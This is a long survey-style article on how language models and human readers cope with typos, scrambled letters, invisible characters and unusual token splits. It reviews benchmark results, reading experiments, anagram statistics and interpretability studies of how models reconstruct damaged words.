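People don't usually make four mistakes in a word. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made one typo per word in 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent of words, either by replacing a letter with one from a nearby key ("expkains") or by swapping two neighbouring letters ("meltde"). For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the text without damaging any word. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four test sets, running each test three times.

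The small errors lowered accuracy far more than the fillers, which had almost no effect. With errors in 10 percent of words, Qwen3.5-9B's GSM8K score fell from 84.5 percent to 70.6 percent for nearby-key errors and 56.9 percent for swaps. Its BoolQ score fell by only about 7 points for either kind of error. With errors in 30 percent of words, the four models' average GSM8K score fell from 69 percent on clean text to 19 percent for nearby-key errors and 11 percent for swaps.

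These losses are surprisingly large compared with those from scrambling. Qwen3-30B lost fewer points when 30 percent of words had their letters completely shuffled than Qwen3.5-9B lost when 10 percent of words had two letters swapped. The models differ in size, but the main reason is probably that the errors Zhu and colleagues introduced can alter numerals. A swap can turn 12 into 21, which changes the answer to the problem. The benchmark will then mark a model wrong even if it reads and solves the altered problem correctly.

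To see how much altered numbers matter, Zhu and colleagues garbled problems that the models had solved in clean form. The models failed 77 percent of the time when a swap altered a numeral and 33 percent of the time when none did, so altered numbers account for much of the damage but not all of it. Another test used problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Garbling the relevant part lowered scores by 21 points, while garbling an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5 points, which could be chance.

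According to Zhu and colleagues, a typing error splits a word into unusual tokens, and these draw attention away from the rest of the problem. Attention determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token as it processes the current one. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the garbled text through Llama-3.1-8B while supplying parts of what the model had computed for the clean text. The swaps had lowered the model's score by 34 points. Restoring the original token content recovered 56 percent of the loss, and restoring content and attention together recovered 71 percent. Restoring the attention alone lowered the score further, presumably because the model then gave full weight to a wrong number or a broken word.

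This experiment used only 100 problems per model, and the broader claim about split words is less certain. In the main results, swaps in 10 percent of words cut Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K accuracy from 69.8 to 42.0 percent. In a separate experiment with 500 problems, the same model at the same error rate fell only from 69.4 to 68.2 percent. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so the two set-ups must have differed in some other way. The claim also doesn't easily explain why errors like those made by scanning software split words more than swaps did, yet barely affected the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the resulting pieces are more familiar to the model. Another reason may be that the number is still recoverable after a scanning error such as "l" for "1", but not after a swap.

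Repairing the text first did not reliably help. A spell-checker recovered 30 percent of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost to nearby-key errors on BoolQ, but it made the swapped texts worse by choosing the wrong dictionary words. When the model corrected the text itself, its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73 to 13 percent because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these studies. With errors in 10 percent of words, its average score over the four test sets fell by 9 points for nearby keys and 5 for swaps. With its reasoning mode set to high, the average fell by 15 and 9 points. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, the opposite of the result for Qwen3 with invisible characters. But they used only 100 questions per test set for the OpenAI models, so the difference of about 5 points between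 the two modes could be due to chance. Longer reasoning also can't recover a number that an error has replaced.

### Other languages

All these tests used mainly English problems. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, imitated human typing errors on the keyboards of different languages and tested 18 open models on five tasks. The models were generally more robust in languages with plenty of training text than in those with little. They also translated mistyped English into other languages more reliably than they translated mistyped text in other languages into English. Both results roughly fit the idea that models tolerate errors partly because their training text contained many of them, but models are also better in every other way at languages with plenty of training text. Instruction tuning improved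 scores on clean text but sometimes made the models more fragile on mistyped text.

Zhu and colleagues adapted their errors to Chinese primary-school maths problems. Replacing a character in 10 percent of words cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 94 to 64 percent, while swapping neighbouring characters cut it to 81 percent. In English, swaps had hurt this model more than replacements. A single Chinese character often means as much as a whole English word, so replacing one removes much more meaning than replacing a letter does. The replacements were also characters close to the originals in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, rather than likely typing mistakes.

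### Text that means something only to a model

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, presented at ICML in 2025, goes beyond damaged sentences to strings that look like gibberish to people but carry meaning for models. Researchers knew such strings mainly from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The study found that the meaning of these strings carries over between models and tasks. Models trained on instructions rewritten in this form also performed about as well as models trained on ordinary instructions, with an average win rate of 49.71 percent in AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares the answers of two models.

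According to the study, the models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the words that remain. This is more like ignoring invisible characters than putting letters back in order, so it is only indirect evidence about scrambled text. Still, it suggests that human readability is a poor guide to what a model can use, which makes GPT-4's success with a sentence that most people find unreadable less of an exception than it first seemed.

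### The same maths test under different damage

The table puts GSM8K scores from the different studies side by side. The prompts and samples differ, so only the large differences mean much.

| Damage | Model | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters shuffled in every word | GPT-4o | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| All letters shuffled in every word | Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0 | 51.3 |
| All letters shuffled in every word over two letters | Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 40.7 |
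| Four typing errors in every word over two letters | Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 1.1 |
| Three invisible characters after each visible one | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 70.6 |
| Three invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 2.2 |
| Two neighbours swapped in 10% of words | GPT-4o | 85 | 67 |
| Two neighbours swapped in 10% of words | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 97 | 82 |
| Two neighbours swapped in 10% of words | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 96 | 73 |

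GPT-4o lost twice as many points when a few characters were swapped as when every word was scrambled. How bad a text looks is therefore a poor predictor of how many points a model will lose. Whether the original can still be worked out matters more. Altered numbers can't be recovered, and even the strongest models do badly on them. Invisible characters leave the whole problem recoverable, and results range from 70.6 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner to almost nothing, depending on the model. Shuffled letters are mostly recoverable too, and results again vary widely between models.

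None of these studies gave fully scrambled words to GPT-5.4. Its drop in performance on text with swapped characters doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-4o at unscrambling, because models fail at the two tasks for different reasons.

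## Word counts and human reading: how much of the message survives

Shuffling the letters within each word of a sentence destroys their order, but it keeps which letters the word has, how many there are, and where the word stands in the sentence. These clues may be enough to restore the text, at least for a reader with a good dictionary and a sense of which words go together.

### How many words fit the letters

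The six letters of "listen" have 720 possible orders. Only about five of these are English words: "listen", "silent", "enlist", "tinsel" and "inlets". Information theory measures such uncertainty in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options:

$$\log_2 720 \approx 9.5 \qquad\qquad \log_2 5 \approx 2.3$$

Someone who knew no English would need 9.5 bits to put the letters of "listen" back in order. A dictionary supplies about 7.2 of them by narrowing the possible orders to five words, which leaves at most 2.3 to come from context. The true figure is lower because the five words are not equally common. "Tinsel", for example, is much rarer than "listen". If the first and last letters stay in place, as in KFL, there are 24 possible orders, and "listen" is the only word among them.

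Most words have fewer anagrams than "listen". Of the fourteen words quoted from the golf sentence, only two have more than one ordinary reading: "wno" could be "won", "own" or "now", and "no" could be "on" or "no". That makes six possible sentences, and only one is grammatical. Without the capital letters, "amRh" could also be "harm", "Meatsrs" could be "streams" and "Gflo" could be "flog", which would make 48 possible sentences instead of six.

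A short program can find the candidate words for each scrambled word. It sorts the letters of every dictionary word alphabetically, so "listen" and its four anagrams are all stored under "eilnst". It then sorts the letters of each scrambled word and looks up the result. This takes almost no time on an ordinary computer. The program would fail on a name missing from its dictionary, such as "Rahm", and it would still have to choose between "won", "own" and "now".

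### Combining the letters with the context

Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, describes the best way to make that choice. Let $s$ be the scrambled string, $c$ the surrounding text and $w$ a candidate word:

$$P(w \mid s, c) = \frac{P(s \mid w)\,P(w \mid c)}{\sum_v P(s \mid v)\,P(v \mid c)}$$

$P(s \mid w)$ is the probability that scrambling $w$ would produce the string $s$, and $P(w \mid c)$ is the probability of $w$ given only the context $c$. The denominator sums over every word $v$ in the vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one.

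Suppose someone scrambles the missing word in "Please ___ to the radio" into "tinles". $P(s \mid w)$ is 1/720 for each of the five anagrams and zero for every other word. Suppose the context alone gives "listen" a probability of 20 percent and the other four anagrams a combined 0.02 percent. The 1/720 cancels out, and the probability of "listen" becomes 0.2 / 0.2002, or 99.9 percent. Neither clue is enough alone, because the context leaves an 80 percent chance of some other word, such as "dance", and the letters leave five candidates.

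When every word is scrambled, the context is uncertain too, and the reader has to consider whole sentences:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid s_1,\dots,s_n) \propto P(w_1,\dots,w_n)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid w_i)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of the sentence as ordinary English, which a language model learns to estimate in pretraining. The other factors measure how well each word fits its letters. For typing errors, these factors are no longer just zero or a constant, because the reader has to judge how likely someone is to type "chagne" when they mean "change".

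Some psychologists think that people read in roughly this way. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'* describes a computer model by Dennis Norris, a researcher there, in which a reader gathers noisy evidence about a word and stops as soon as there is enough. A reader who has made out the letters of "read", but isn't yet sure whether the middle ones are "ea" or "ae", can stop, because "raed" isn't a word. This works because the reader already knows roughly where the letters are. With no information about position, "dear" and "dare" would fit too. According to the page, not all reading researchers accept the model, but it simulates a wider range of data than any other.

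### Counting the ambiguous words

For *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Gianluca Sperduti and Alejandro Moreo counted how many English words become indistinguishable when a reader ignores letter order. They used the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of British writing and speech. Splitting it at the spaces gave 1,094,782 distinct words. They sorted the letters of each word alphabetically, once with the first and last letters fixed and once with no letters fixed. Two words collapse if sorting makes them identical. "Form" and "from" collapse even with their outer letters fixed, while "silence" and "license" collapse only when every letter can move.

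| | Outer letters fixed | All letters free |
|---|---|---|
| Words that collapse | 1,372 | 13,904 |
| Forms they collapse into | 681 | 5,703 |
| Share of the vocabulary | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Approximate occurrences in the corpus | 2.5 million | 35.7 million |
| BERT picks the right word | 96.6% | 97.0% |

When all letters can move, more than a third of the words in ordinary text have at least one possible alternative. With the outer letters fixed, only about one in forty does. These figures are based on the number of occurrences, calculated by multiplying the number of collapsing words by their average frequency. Sperduti and Moreo instead use the share of the vocabulary that collapses, and conclude that collapse is rare. But a vocabulary of a million words consists mostly of rare words, and those that collapse include some of the most common in English, such as "how" and "who".

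An alternative matters only if it is plausible in context. Sperduti and Moreo tested this with BERT, an older language model trained to fill in blanks. They blanked out each collapsing word and checked whether BERT scored the original above its alternatives. In "I am originally ___ New York", for example, "from" should score higher than "form". As the last row of the table shows, the original scored highest about 97 percent of the time in both conditions. At these error rates, BERT would get about one word in a hundred wrong across the whole corpus with all letters free, and fewer than one in a thousand with the outer letters fixed.

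BERT may not have needed the context to do this well. "With" is so much more common than "whit" that always choosing "with" would almost never be wrong, and Sperduti and Moreo don't report how well always choosing the more common word would do overall. But their examples suggest that BERT did more than that, because it recognised "form" 99.7 percent of the time and "cloud" 99.9 percent, although their anagrams "from" and "could" are far more common.

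BERT did worst on unusual words. It chose "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39 percent of the time, and "premiss", an old spelling of "premise", over "impress" only 31 percent of the time. A person would rarely confuse "premiss" with "impress" in a sentence, so some of these errors probably come from BERT's unfamiliarity with British spellings, and real ambiguity may be even rarer than its error rate suggests. The count also ignores capitals, so it treats "Crusoe" and "course" as the same word, although the capital C would distinguish them in Scrambled Bench.

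However, BERT received the rest of the sentence in normal spelling. In a fully scrambled sentence, the neighbouring words are scrambled too. But nearly two-thirds of the words in running text can't be rearranged into another word, so a reader who knows the vocabulary can identify them from their letters and use them as context for the others. Full scrambling in English therefore usually leaves enough information to recover almost the whole text.

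### How well people read misplaced letters

The corpus counts can't show how much of this information people use, because people don't look up sorted letters in a dictionary. *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (Rawlinson, 1976), a doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, reported about 36 experiments with adults and children. Some kept the first two and last two letters of each word and either shuffled the letters in between or replaced them with x's. If letters in the wrong place were useless, the two versions would be equally hard to read.

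Rawlinson concluded that readers identify the middle letters mostly regardless of position, and that a word can be recognisable if it has enough of the right letters, even out of place. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, shuffling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full A4 page. The size of the effect is hard to judge because Rawlinson's summary of the thesis gives no scores and reviewers rejected his papers on it. He also remarked that children develop word-recognition skills nobody teaches them, sometimes despite being taught different ones. The ability to read jumbled words is therefore a by-product of ordinary reading in people too.

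Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured more precisely how much scrambling hinders reading. Thirty students at the University of Durham read eighty sentences while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in every content word of more than four letters, about 40 percent of all words.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute |
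|---|---|---|
| None | The boy could not solve the problem | 255 |
| Inside the word | The boy cuold not slove the probelm | 227 |
| At the end | The boy coudl not sloev the problme | 189 |
| At the beginning | The boy oculd not oslve the rpoblem | 163 |

Swapping letters inside the word slowed reading by 11 percent, at the end by 26 percent and at the beginning by 36 percent. If all the delay came from the altered words, an internal swap added about 0.07 seconds per word and a swap at the beginning about a third of a second. The students still answered most comprehension questions correctly, although half said they hadn't understood a few words. Rayner and colleagues point out that reading would probably slow down more if every word contained a swap.

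Replacing letters does much more harm than moving them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading took twice as long when similar-looking letters replaced the inner ones ("pncblem"), three times as long when the replacements looked different ("prkylem"), and four times as long when different-looking letters replaced the first ones ("fyoblem"). They conclude that readers need a word's letters and can't rely on context alone. The Bayesian account predicts this, because moving letters keeps all the evidence about which letters the word has, while replacing them removes some and adds false evidence. Qwen3-30B's results on garbled maths problems fit the same pattern.

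The first and last letters seem to matter for different reasons. In ordinary print, each has a space on one side, so fewer neighbours interfere with it visually. Later eye-movement experiments removed this advantage by filling the gaps between words with hash marks, or by adding a space between all the letters. The first letter still mattered more than the inner ones, but the last letter did so only when it had less interference from its neighbours or was close to the centre of vision. So the last letter's role in human reading comes largely from eyesight, which a language model processing text doesn't have. The first letter's role seems to come from how people store or look up words, so it is the more interesting parallel to Cao and colleagues' finding that models also benefit most from keeping the first letter.

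### When every letter can move

The golf sentence is scrambled far more heavily than text with two letters swapped, and it loses most of what makes the famous jumbled paragraph easy to read. Even words such as "the" and "and", which mark the grammar, are scrambled. The scrambled words also often don't sound like the originals, whereas "toatl" still sounds like "total". Scrambling can also produce misleading words, as in the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's harder version of the paragraph, which begins "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery" and contains "arc", "crag", "dim" and "tins".

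Agrawal, Hari and Arun studied jumbled words one at a time in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* (2020). They showed sixteen people a string of letters for a fifth of a second and asked whether it was a word. People took longer to reject "PENICL" than "VTAOCE", a heavily scrambled "OCTAVE". This fits the idea that the brain compares a string with the words it has stored, and is slower to reject one that looks like a stored word, as "PENICL" looks like "PENCIL".

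Agrawal and colleagues predicted these response times fairly well from the letters' shapes and positions. The correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.33 for a version of edit distance. Edit distance, which is also the basis of Cao and colleagues' recovery rate, may therefore be a poor measure of how hard a scrambled passage is for a person to read.

If a scrambled word no longer resembles the original, the reader has to solve it as an anagram. In *Brain Activations and Functional Connectivity Patterns*, the median participant solved 60 percent of the anagrams. Sudden insights took a median of 5.7 seconds, and solutions worked out step by step usually took longer. In one experiment in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, participants solved only 53 to 57 percent, even with hints. By comparison, the students in Rayner and colleagues' study spent less than a quarter of a second on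 each word of normal text.

The words in these puzzles had no surrounding sentence, so the puzzles probably make full scrambling look harder than it is. Many words in a real sentence are short, and a three-letter word has at most six orders. With time and a pencil, a reader could probably restore much of the golf sentence. But this would be puzzle-solving rather than reading, and the low scores on single anagrams show that people often fail to find a word even when they can see all its letters.

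### People, models and the same sentences

No published study seems to have given people and language models the same fully scrambled sentences and compared their restorations. Yu and colleagues' comparison with human readers relies mostly on older research. The abstract of *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* calls text with nearly all its words scrambled "almost unreadable to humans" but doesn't mention a reading test. That is plausible for someone reading at normal speed. GPT-4 might not beat a person with a dictionary and half an hour, so a fair comparison would have to set a time limit.

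The human results also don't apply directly to language models, because people see letters while models receive tokens. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit cites experiments with very faint print in which readers recognised words only as well as they could identify the individual letters. To calculate $P(s \mid w)$, a model would have to know which letters are in the pieces of the scrambled word and in the whole-word token for the original. Itzhak and Levy's results suggest that the embeddings of older models contained only part of this information.

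Sperduti and Moreo, who trained small versions of BERT on scrambled text, acknowledge that a model may treat "peorsn" as a new item unrelated to "person". The scrambled word still contains the letters that identify it, but the model can use them only if it has learned how its tokens are spelled. BERT didn't face this difficulty in the disambiguation test, where it received a blank and a list of correctly spelled candidates.

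## Measurements inside the model: how the words are recovered

The letters of a scrambled sentence are usually enough to identify its words, but a model still has to get from a few odd fragments to the right word. Researchers can study this process directly in open models, where they can choose the input tokens and record the numbers the model computes. They can't do this with GPT-4, so the evidence comes from models that are mostly much worse at unscrambling.

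A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding and changes as the model adds information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that bring in this information, and each head gives its own weights to the earlier tokens.

### Splitting words without changing a letter

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is an early version of the study of invisible characters. It tested models on correctly spelled GSM8K problems with every character as a separate token, to distinguish the effect of broken tokens from that of misplaced letters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

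| Model | Usual tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |

The larger models lose only a few points. Qwen3-30B loses less than 3, compared with 53 when the researchers later shuffled the letters in every word longer than two letters. Broken tokens therefore cause little of the difficulty for a model like this, but much of it for the smallest models. The models' answers didn't mention the strange input or include a clean copy of the problem.

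This test may still understate how much scrambling disrupts tokens. Single letters are not misleading, and a model will have seen many of them in initials, lists and spelled-out words. A scrambled word also produces longer pieces, some of which belong to other words. "Magltheuansr", for example, contains "the". Giving each character its own token helped with the inserted capital A's, and might help with scrambled words too. Feeding in scrambled words letter by letter would show how much of the difficulty comes from misleading pieces and how much from the order of the letters.

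Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions and again found that larger models in a family cope better. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, single-character tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Size alone is not enough, since Mistral-7B, which is as large as the best of these models, fell from 83.5 to 25.1 percent, about what it would get by guessing among four answers.

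In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) split the text less severely. With a set probability, they replaced each of a prompt's usual tokens with shorter tokens that spell the same thing, chosen at random from all the possible splits. For instance, "probable" can become "prob" and "able". They call this retokenization. Since the characters stay the same, any change in the model's behaviour must come from the splits.

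In one test, Jain and colleagues measured how well a model recognises a text it has just processed in a different split. They had OLMo-2-7B, an open model with saved versions from many points in its training, predict 50 Wikipedia passages token by token. On the passages alone, its average penalty, the quantity that pretraining reduces, was about 2.5, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 8 percent. When they put a retokenized copy in front of each passage and told the model that the two texts were identical, the penalty dropped to about 0.06, or a probability of 94 percent. The model could evidently match the unusual pieces to the usual tokens.

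Versions from early in training couldn't do this. The skill kept improving after the model's predictions without the copy had levelled off, so the ordinary prediction error on these passages would not have shown the improvement. Some of the improvement may just be better copying. Pretraining gives a model some practice with different splits of the same word, but no one had trained OLMo-2 to treat the splits as equivalent.

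Jain and colleagues also compared hidden states. They gave OLMo-2-7B programming problems in the usual split and in many others, and recorded the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. For each layer $\ell$ and each alternative split $\mu$, they calculated the difference:

$$x_\ell^\mu = h_\ell^\mu - h_\ell^0$$

Here $h_\ell^0$ is the hidden state with the usual tokens and $h_\ell^\mu$ is the hidden state with the alternative split. During training, the average difference between them shrank in every layer shown except the last, where it grew. The last layer only rescales the output of the layer before it, so this growth probably reflects scale more than how the model treats the split. Typing errors produced the same pattern. Over pretraining, the model therefore came to process both resplit and mistyped prompts more like normal ones.

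The differences never disappeared, and they affected performance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B failed more often with retokenized prompts, and its failures increased with the share of tokens split. Qwen3-8B did only slightly worse with retokenized prompts. Jain and colleagues suggest that models become robust to different splits mainly through post-training, because OLMo-2's results on retokenized prompts improved sharply at that stage. But its results on normal prompts also improved sharply, so post-training may simply have improved its programming overall.

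### Following a scrambled word through the layers

If broken tokens do little harm to a large model, it must have some way of putting the pieces back together. Wei and colleagues tried to measure how far this process gets in each layer. They used three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, and 7,556 samples from a collection of reading comprehension passages. In each sample they scrambled one target word of at least ten letters that the tokenizer normally keeps as a single token. They kept the first and last letters in place and shuffled a stretch covering a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the letters between them. At the halfway level, "relationship" became "relatinioshp".

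They then compared the hidden state of the intact word, $x_o$, with that of the scrambled word's last fragment, $x_s$, at the same layer:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{x_o \cdot x_s}{\lVert x_o\rVert\,\lVert x_s\rVert}$$

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The researchers chose the last fragment because these models process text from left to right, so only the last fragment's hidden state can contain information from all the others.

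At the start, the fragment had nothing in common with the intact word, even when the word was only lightly scrambled. The similarity then rose from layer to layer. Wei and colleagues call the final match near-perfect when a quarter of the inner letters were shuffled. When all of them were shuffled, the similarity ended at about 0.5. Wei and colleagues say this is 30 percent lower than the near-perfect match, so "near-perfect" probably means about 0.7 or 0.8.

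The hidden states for a scrambled word and its original could differ even if the model had identified the word perfectly, since it may also keep track of the misspelling. A similarity of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model recovered half the words, or half of each word. Keeping track of misspellings would help the model predict the next token, because a text with one garbled word is likely to contain more. It might also explain why, in the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger model reinterprets such words as unrelated to the originals, but it may instead have recognised them and gone on to predict a different continuation.

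To check the score, Wei and colleagues tested whether lower similarity goes with a bigger change in the model's predictions for the following text. They compared pairs of scrambling levels for the same word and found that the relationship held more often when the levels were further apart, and almost 100 percent of the time at the maximum distance. However, pairs at that distance compare a fully scrambled word with the unscrambled one, which matches itself perfectly and leaves the predictions unchanged, so the relationship is bound to hold. Comparing two scrambled versions would be a real test, but the published averages mix those comparisons with ones against the original word.

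In the smallest model, several attention heads gave a lot of weight to a word's own fragments. Heads 2 and 3 of the lowest layer did so whenever the word was scrambled, and heads 14, 24 and 25 of the last layer did so whether it was scrambled or not. The same heads were involved at every level of scrambling. This suggests that some heads regularly gather the fragments of a word, starting in the lowest layer.

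Wei and colleagues also report that the models attend more to a word the more scrambled it is. This finding is less certain, because they add up the attention to all of the word's tokens. An intact target word has only one token, while a scrambled one has several, and heavier scrambling probably produces more. The total could therefore rise simply because there are more tokens.

### Does the model use the surrounding words?

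Wei and colleagues claim that context hardly matters. They replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the other words with underscores, and the similarity scores barely changed, apart from a slight drop when no context remained. This was true even for words with all their inner letters shuffled. They conclude that language models rely on the form of a word, whereas people turn to context when the form isn't enough.

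This result is much less surprising given the words they tested. Few words of ten or more letters have an anagram, and even fewer have one with the same first and last letters. The letters of "relationship" are enough to identify it, so the model doesn't need context. Context would matter much more for an ambiguous word such as "wno" in the golf sentence.

The models also have only part of the context when they reach the scrambled word. In "Please tinles to the radio", the best clue, "radio", comes after the scrambled word. The hidden state of the word's last fragment can't contain anything about the radio, because the model hasn't processed that part yet. The model can use the whole sentence later, when it answers a question or writes out a restored version, but Wei and colleagues didn't measure that.

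Still, their result is informative. The similarity of 0.5 suggests that the models didn't fully use the letters in heavily scrambled words. A reader with imperfect knowledge of the letters should benefit from context, even if a perfect reader would need only the letters. At the point where Wei and colleagues measured, the Llama models showed almost no such benefit, which counts against the idea that they mostly guess scrambled words from the words before them.

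Cao and colleagues had earlier found signs that context does help. They gave Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters the dialogues and questions from DREAM, with various kinds of scrambling, and recorded the hidden state of the last token at each layer. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the hidden state alone. They trained the probes on a mixture of clean and scrambled examples and tested them on each kind separately.

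The larger models' hidden states were generally more informative when some words were intact or when the outer letters stayed in place. With every word fully scrambled, even the 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states gave the probe little information about the answer. The probe's accuracy also changed across the layers much as it did for text whose letters had been replaced with random ones. In the 20th layer, for example, accuracy rose for every kind of text except those two. This fits the same model's poor results on the DREAM questions themselves.

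The two studies seem to conflict because they measured different things. Wei and colleagues tested whether the model recovers a single word, while Cao and colleagues tested whether it has enough information to answer a question about a whole dialogue. When only 20 percent of a dialogue is scrambled, the intact words may be enough to answer the question, even if they don't help the model read the scrambled ones. So the probes don't show that the models used context to recover words. Testing this would require scrambling short words that have several plausible anagrams, varying the text before and after them, and checking which word the model chooses.

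The near-failure on fully scrambled dialogues is also compatible with the partial recovery of single words. Wei and colleagues' target words kept their outer letters and usually appeared among normally spelled words, whereas in the dialogues every letter could move and every neighbouring word was scrambled too. A simple probe might also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

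### Switching parts of the model off

Finding a word in a hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses it. The word could be a by-product of some other computation. Similarity scores, probes and attention weights all have this weakness. A stronger test is to change something inside the model and see whether its answers get worse.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* studied how typos affect neurons, the individual values that a model computes between its layers' inputs and outputs. The model had to name the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The researchers inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition, as in "youneg". They looked for neurons that responded more strongly to the typo than to the correctly spelled word, both when that word was left whole and when it was split into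 as many tokens as the typo. They called the half percent of neurons with the largest difference "typo neurons".

In the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy on mistyped definitions from 86 to 73 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons did no harm. But switching off the typo neurons also lowered accuracy on clean definitions, from 100 to 84 percent. In the 27-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on both mistyped and clean definitions. The neurons evidently matter for understanding definitions in general, as the researchers acknowledge, and the experiment doesn't identify a separate mechanism for repairing typos.

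The location of the neurons varied between models. Gemma 2 had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. All of them had many in the middle layers, which the researchers link to the use of wider context. They base this link on other studies of what middle layers usually do, and did not test it by changing the context.

Yang and colleagues came closer to testing whether models rebuild words and then use them. They gave models correctly spelled questions split into one token per character, and compared the hidden state at each position with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They counted a word's usual token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96 percent of the usual tokens in at least one layer. Counting a match at any position is lenient, but they got similar results when they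 checked only the positions of the word's own characters.

To test whether the model needs the recovered word, they removed it. At each of the word's characters, they changed the hidden state $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w\rangle\, w$$

Here $w$ is the list of numbers that represents the word when the model chooses its output, and $\langle h, w\rangle$ measures how strongly $h$ points in the direction of $w$. The operation is meant to delete only that word from the hidden state. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers did this from an early layer onwards, but hardly changed when they started in a later layer. They conclude that the model rebuilds words early, uses them to understand the question, and then no longer needs them.

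This is better evidence than a probe can give, but the experiment has weaknesses. An intervention that starts earlier affects more layers, so it should do more damage regardless of which layers use the word. The formula removes the word's exact share of the hidden state only if $w$ has a length of one. If $w$ is longer, the formula subtracts too much and may disrupt the model in other ways. Deleting an unrelated word the same way would show how much of the damage comes from the disruption itself, but the main experiment doesn't include this comparison.

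A second intervention stopped the characters of each word from attending to one another. Accuracy fell much more when the block began at an early layer than when it began later. When the researchers blocked this attention only in the first five layers, the model recovered fewer words. This result is stronger evidence that the letters of a word exchange information soon after they enter the model, because the test affects a fixed set of early layers and measures recovery directly. It also supports Wei and colleagues' suggestion that the attention heads they found in the lowest layer help assemble the word.

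The amount of recovery doesn't predict how well a model handles single characters. On ARC-Easy, the search found at most 54 percent of the usual tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and 70 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, yet Qwen lost 2.3 points of accuracy and Llama lost 35.8. The timing of recovery seems to matter more than the amount. Llama recovered only about a quarter of its tokens in the early layers and most of the rest much later, and removing the tokens recovered late made little difference. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, models with more early recovery also handled single characters better. Yang and colleagues can't fully explain the differences between families. Qwen may represent recovered words in a form that doesn't closely match its embeddings, so that the search misses many of them.

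Longer words were generally harder to recover. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 86 percent of two-letter tokens but only 39 percent of those with five letters or more. Having few anagrams therefore made Wei and colleagues' long target words easier to recover, but their length made them harder because the model had to combine more letters.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the letters were always in the right order. A model that can join "t", "h" and "e" into "the" may still fail to recognise the word in "eth". The closest experiment with misplaced letters is Zhu and colleagues' test with swapped neighbouring letters. Restoring the clean token content undid much of the damage, which shows where the damage was but not how a model repairs it unaided. Interventions on fully scrambled words would be more informative, ideally in a model that can restore them well.

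### Writing out a clean copy first

A model can write out the restored text and then use it, rather than doing all the repair internally. GPT-4 did this with the scrambled problem about yo-yos. Zhuo and colleagues studied this strategy in Qwen3-30B without thinking mode, using maths problems with one invisible character after each visible one. They sorted its answers by whether it first wrote a correct clean copy of the problem, a copy with mistakes or omissions, or no copy at all. The brackets show how often it then solved the problem.

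| Prompt | Correct copy | Flawed copy | No copy | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 22.4% (93% solved) | 44.9% (28%) | 32.7% (33%) | 43.4% |
| Told to remove the characters | 82.2% (76%) | 17.2% (28%) | 0.5% (0%) | 66.0% |
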